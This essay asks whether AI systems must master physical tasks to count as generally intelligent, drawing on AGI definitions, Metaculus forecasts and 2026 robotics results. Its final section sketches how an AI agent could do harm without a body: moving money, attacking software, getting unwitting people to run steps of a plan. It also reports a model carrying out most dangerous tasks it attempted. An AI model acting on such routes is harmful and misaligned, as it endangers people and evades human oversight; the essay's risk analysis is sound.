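Some definitions of AGI don't require physical skill. *Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades a system by how well it performs on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Physical ability adds to a system's generality but isn't required. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten areas of ability include reasoning, memory and visual processing,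 but not handling objects.

In February 2026, four researchers went further and argued in *Nature* that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal olympiad results, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The researchers say that leading language models meet the first two levels, and neither level lists a physical task.

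Other definitions do include physical skill. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson wanted human-level AI to do the tasks people are paid for, which would include plumbing. The programmer John Carmack's test combines physical skill with learning. He suggested, as quoted in Notes by Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*, that anyone who expects "full embodied AGI" soon should ask a dancing humanoid to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game.

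OpenAI's definition is less clear about physical skill. It requires systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", so whether a system needs physical skill to qualify depends on how much of that work is physical.

The first premise is true by definition if you adopt Wozniak's test, but then the conclusion means little more than that AI can't yet make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The premise is false under the definition in *Levels of AGI*, which makes dropped plates irrelevant. Choosing a definition doesn't change what any model can do. But sceptics can fairly say that they didn't invent the physical requirement after AI passed the other tests, since Wozniak proposed the coffee test around 2010, long before language models could write a decent essay.

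The line between cognitive and physical tasks is less clear than some definitions assume. Holding a wet cup takes enough finger strength, but it also requires choosing a grip, estimating the weight and predicting which way the cup will slip. A definition that excludes every task involving hands also excludes these judgements.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from February 2026, defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, with no single scale to measure it. On this view, even a very capable AI will sometimes fail at a task that seems obvious, and that failure doesn't by itself show that it lacks general intelligence. This is a good defence of a model that can't load a dishwasher, but a weaker one of a model that can't handle objects at all, because so many human goals involve handling objects.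 The paper also warns against the opposite mistake of inferring broad ability from a high score on one type of test, such as an IQ test.

### Two forecasts on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about when general AI will arrive, and only the stricter one, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a robot. The system must follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car "when equipped with appropriate actuators".

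| | Weaker question | Stricter question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | A Turing test | A Turing test in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Physical task | None | Assembling the model car |
| Other criteria | Narrower tests, such as school mathematics and an Atari game | High competence in many fields |
| Median forecast, 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The difference is about four years, but the tougher conversation test could account for some or even most of it, so it doesn't measure how far physical skill lags. If the remaining criteria are at least as hard as the weaker question's, dropping the model car requirement would bring the stricter date forward by at most about four years.

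However, the stricter forecast does cover robotics, because its question can't resolve until a system has passed every part, including the assembly task. Forecasters who see a 50% chance of this by October 2032 should therefore see at least a 50% chance of a robot assembling the car by then. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain still placed IKEA furniture assembly at their lowest level of readiness.

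The assembly requirement is also easier to meet than it sounds, because one successful demonstration is enough. A robot that succeeds only 10% of the time could eventually meet Metaculus's requirement, but it would be too unreliable to depend on. Both medians predate GPT-6 Astra's release in September, so they don't reflect its results with robot arms.

### How badly AI systems do

AI systems still handle physical tasks badly. Figure's humanoid failed in 44% of its trials in unfamiliar homes, and nine language models put a simulated dish in the rack in only 5 of 90 episodes in total.

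The claim that AI systems learn physical tasks slowly has become less certain. Around the start of September 2026, Understanding AI wrote that nobody had figured out how to make robots as flexible as human workers. Its reporter had seen a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse take about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. Galbot had to train the robot on every new product. This took only about five minutes, but a new employee can pick up an unfamiliar box without training.

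The same article gives an example from Pete Florence, the head of Generalist. Suppose a robot has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given one with buckles. A person would barely notice the difference, but it's unclear whether current robots could cope.

Some later results were better. In January, Benjie Holson had published a second set of challenges, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI reported that it knew of no solution. That September, however, Figure's humanoid was making beds in strangers' homes, though not necessarily to Holson's standards. By November, GR00T 2 could learn some short tasks from a few demonstrations, although NVIDIA had selected favourable ones.

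Kelly's complaint about continuous learning may be more damaging to the case that AI is general than the dropped dishes are. He wrote in February that a robot that fails at a task today will fail in exactly the same way tomorrow. This is too strong, because Physical Intelligence retrains its policies on their own failures, and the language models in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test kept notes and code from their practice runs. But someone has to organise the retraining, and a model's notes are a poor substitute for years of experience. The same weakness affects AI in office work, so it limits AI's generality in a way that poor grip doesn't.

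### The paralysed person

A common reply to the sceptics is that paralysis doesn't make a person less intelligent. For most of his career, the physicist Stephen Hawking couldn't do simple physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher, but nobody concluded that his intelligence was narrow. Clinical reports on children with spinal muscular atrophy, which causes muscle weakness, also support this reply, though they are few and their findings are mixed. Being unable to do physical tasks therefore isn't enough to show a lack of general intelligence.

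Sceptics can answer that Hawking's limits were in his nerves and muscles. He knew how to hold a cup and could have done it with a healthy body. A model, by contrast, may fail at a chore that a remote operator can do with the same robot. The Metaculus question makes a similar distinction by supplying the actuators and testing what the system does with them.

A fair comparison would give the person the model's other handicaps, such as a delay of several seconds before each movement and no sense of touch. Butter-Bench came close to this for planning by having people and language models use the same robot and tools. People did far better, and the robot's body can't explain that gap. About a year later, however, Astra's plans worked nearly as well as correct steps did on RoboMME.

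The comparison with paralysis fails for many of today's models, but that doesn't make the sceptics right. A person can have trouble controlling movement while their other abilities are unaffected. Children with developmental coordination disorder, for example, are unusually clumsy without having any muscle disease, and many are as intelligent as their classmates. A model that fails to control a good robot lacks a skill that most people have, but its reasoning may be as broad as it seemed before the test.

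### One model for text and robot arms

The sceptics' conclusion that AI is narrow has been less convincing since 2026, when a single model became able to do both writing and physical work. GPT-6 Astra answers questions, writes software, plays through Portal and moves a robot arm, all with the same weights.

One network that does many things isn't enough to refute the sceptics, though. Learning to chat didn't visibly improve Gato's block stacking, so a sceptic could reasonably call Gato a collection of narrow skills in one network. A model that used what it had learned from text and images to do physical tasks it had never practised would be stronger evidence against the sceptics.

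Some of Astra's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model's skills are all separate. It did better than a specialised robot model on Robocurve's unusual tasks, and in RoboDojo it could arrange number tiles to make the largest possible number. Its knowledge of how to order digits did not come from robot data.

The best robot results come from the models whose training is least known. Anthropic's July models are a fairly clean test of transfer, because the company had made no concerted effort to train them for robotics. They were poor at controlling an arm directly. Astra and its successors do far better, but OpenAI may have trained them to use robots. If it did, part of the improvement came from that training, as it did for Gato.

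Some of the robot's performance comes from the software around the model, so the transfer from text to robotics is clearest for recognising objects, planning and writing code, and weakest for physical contact. GPT-6.2 Astra played a toy piano without a mistake but broke a fragile dish. The fact that one model can both work with text and control robot arms is evidence against the claim that AI is a collection of narrow skills, but it doesn't show that the model has general physical skill.

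In principle, a developer could set up a cleaner test by documenting that a model had trained on no robot data and having outsiders evaluate it on new physical tasks with a good robot and harness. If such models kept improving at these tasks as they got better at language and code, it would be hard to argue that their abilities are narrow. The sceptics would have a better case if the models improved only after robot training.

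### What the lag means for risk

If AI systems can't handle objects well, they may be less dangerous. A model that can't work in a laboratory, repair a power line or replace a failed server needs people to do these things, and people can refuse, ask questions or switch it off.

Kelly made a related argument in 2017 against what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Curing cancer takes experiments on living cells, and no amount of thinking makes cells grow faster. Without experiments, prototypes and failures, he wrote, "an intelligence can have thoughts but not results". He considered a takeover by superhuman AI a remote possibility but still supported work on giving AI values that match ours.

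Robots also spread slowly after they first work. Understanding AI compares them with self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford said it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. A decade after that announcement, even Waymo, which has done much better than most, operates in only 11 cities. Agility Robotics still keeps its deployed humanoids in enclosures away from workers, and 1X has excluded families with young children from a home testing programme planned for late 2026.

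However, an AI agent can do many kinds of harm without physical skill. If it can use a computer, it can send messages, move money and attack other software. It can also get people to do physical work. A laboratory that fills orders by email may not know whether a person or a program placed one, and a courier needn't know what a parcel is for. Someone who does one small step of a plan may have no reason to refuse.

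Robots are improving too. Narayanan's warning about false comfort in AI as Normal Technology applies to safety as well as jobs, since a sudden advance in robotics would leave little time to prepare for its effects on either. If Isola is right, a better model could also reach many robots at once over the internet. People can't count on the models to refuse, since Astra carried out most of the dangerous tasks it attempted in Robocurve's September tests.

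Low reliability protects people less than it might seem. A household robot has to succeed almost every time to be useful, but some kinds of harm take only one success, and breaking things is easier than handling them carefully.

The lag in physical skill is a more serious obstacle to an AI system that tried to operate entirely without people. It would have to run mines, factories and power stations for years and repair its own robots, and nothing in the 2026 tests comes close to that. The lag offers little protection against harm done through computers or through people. Nobody designed or maintains it as a safeguard, and robotics companies are working to remove it.
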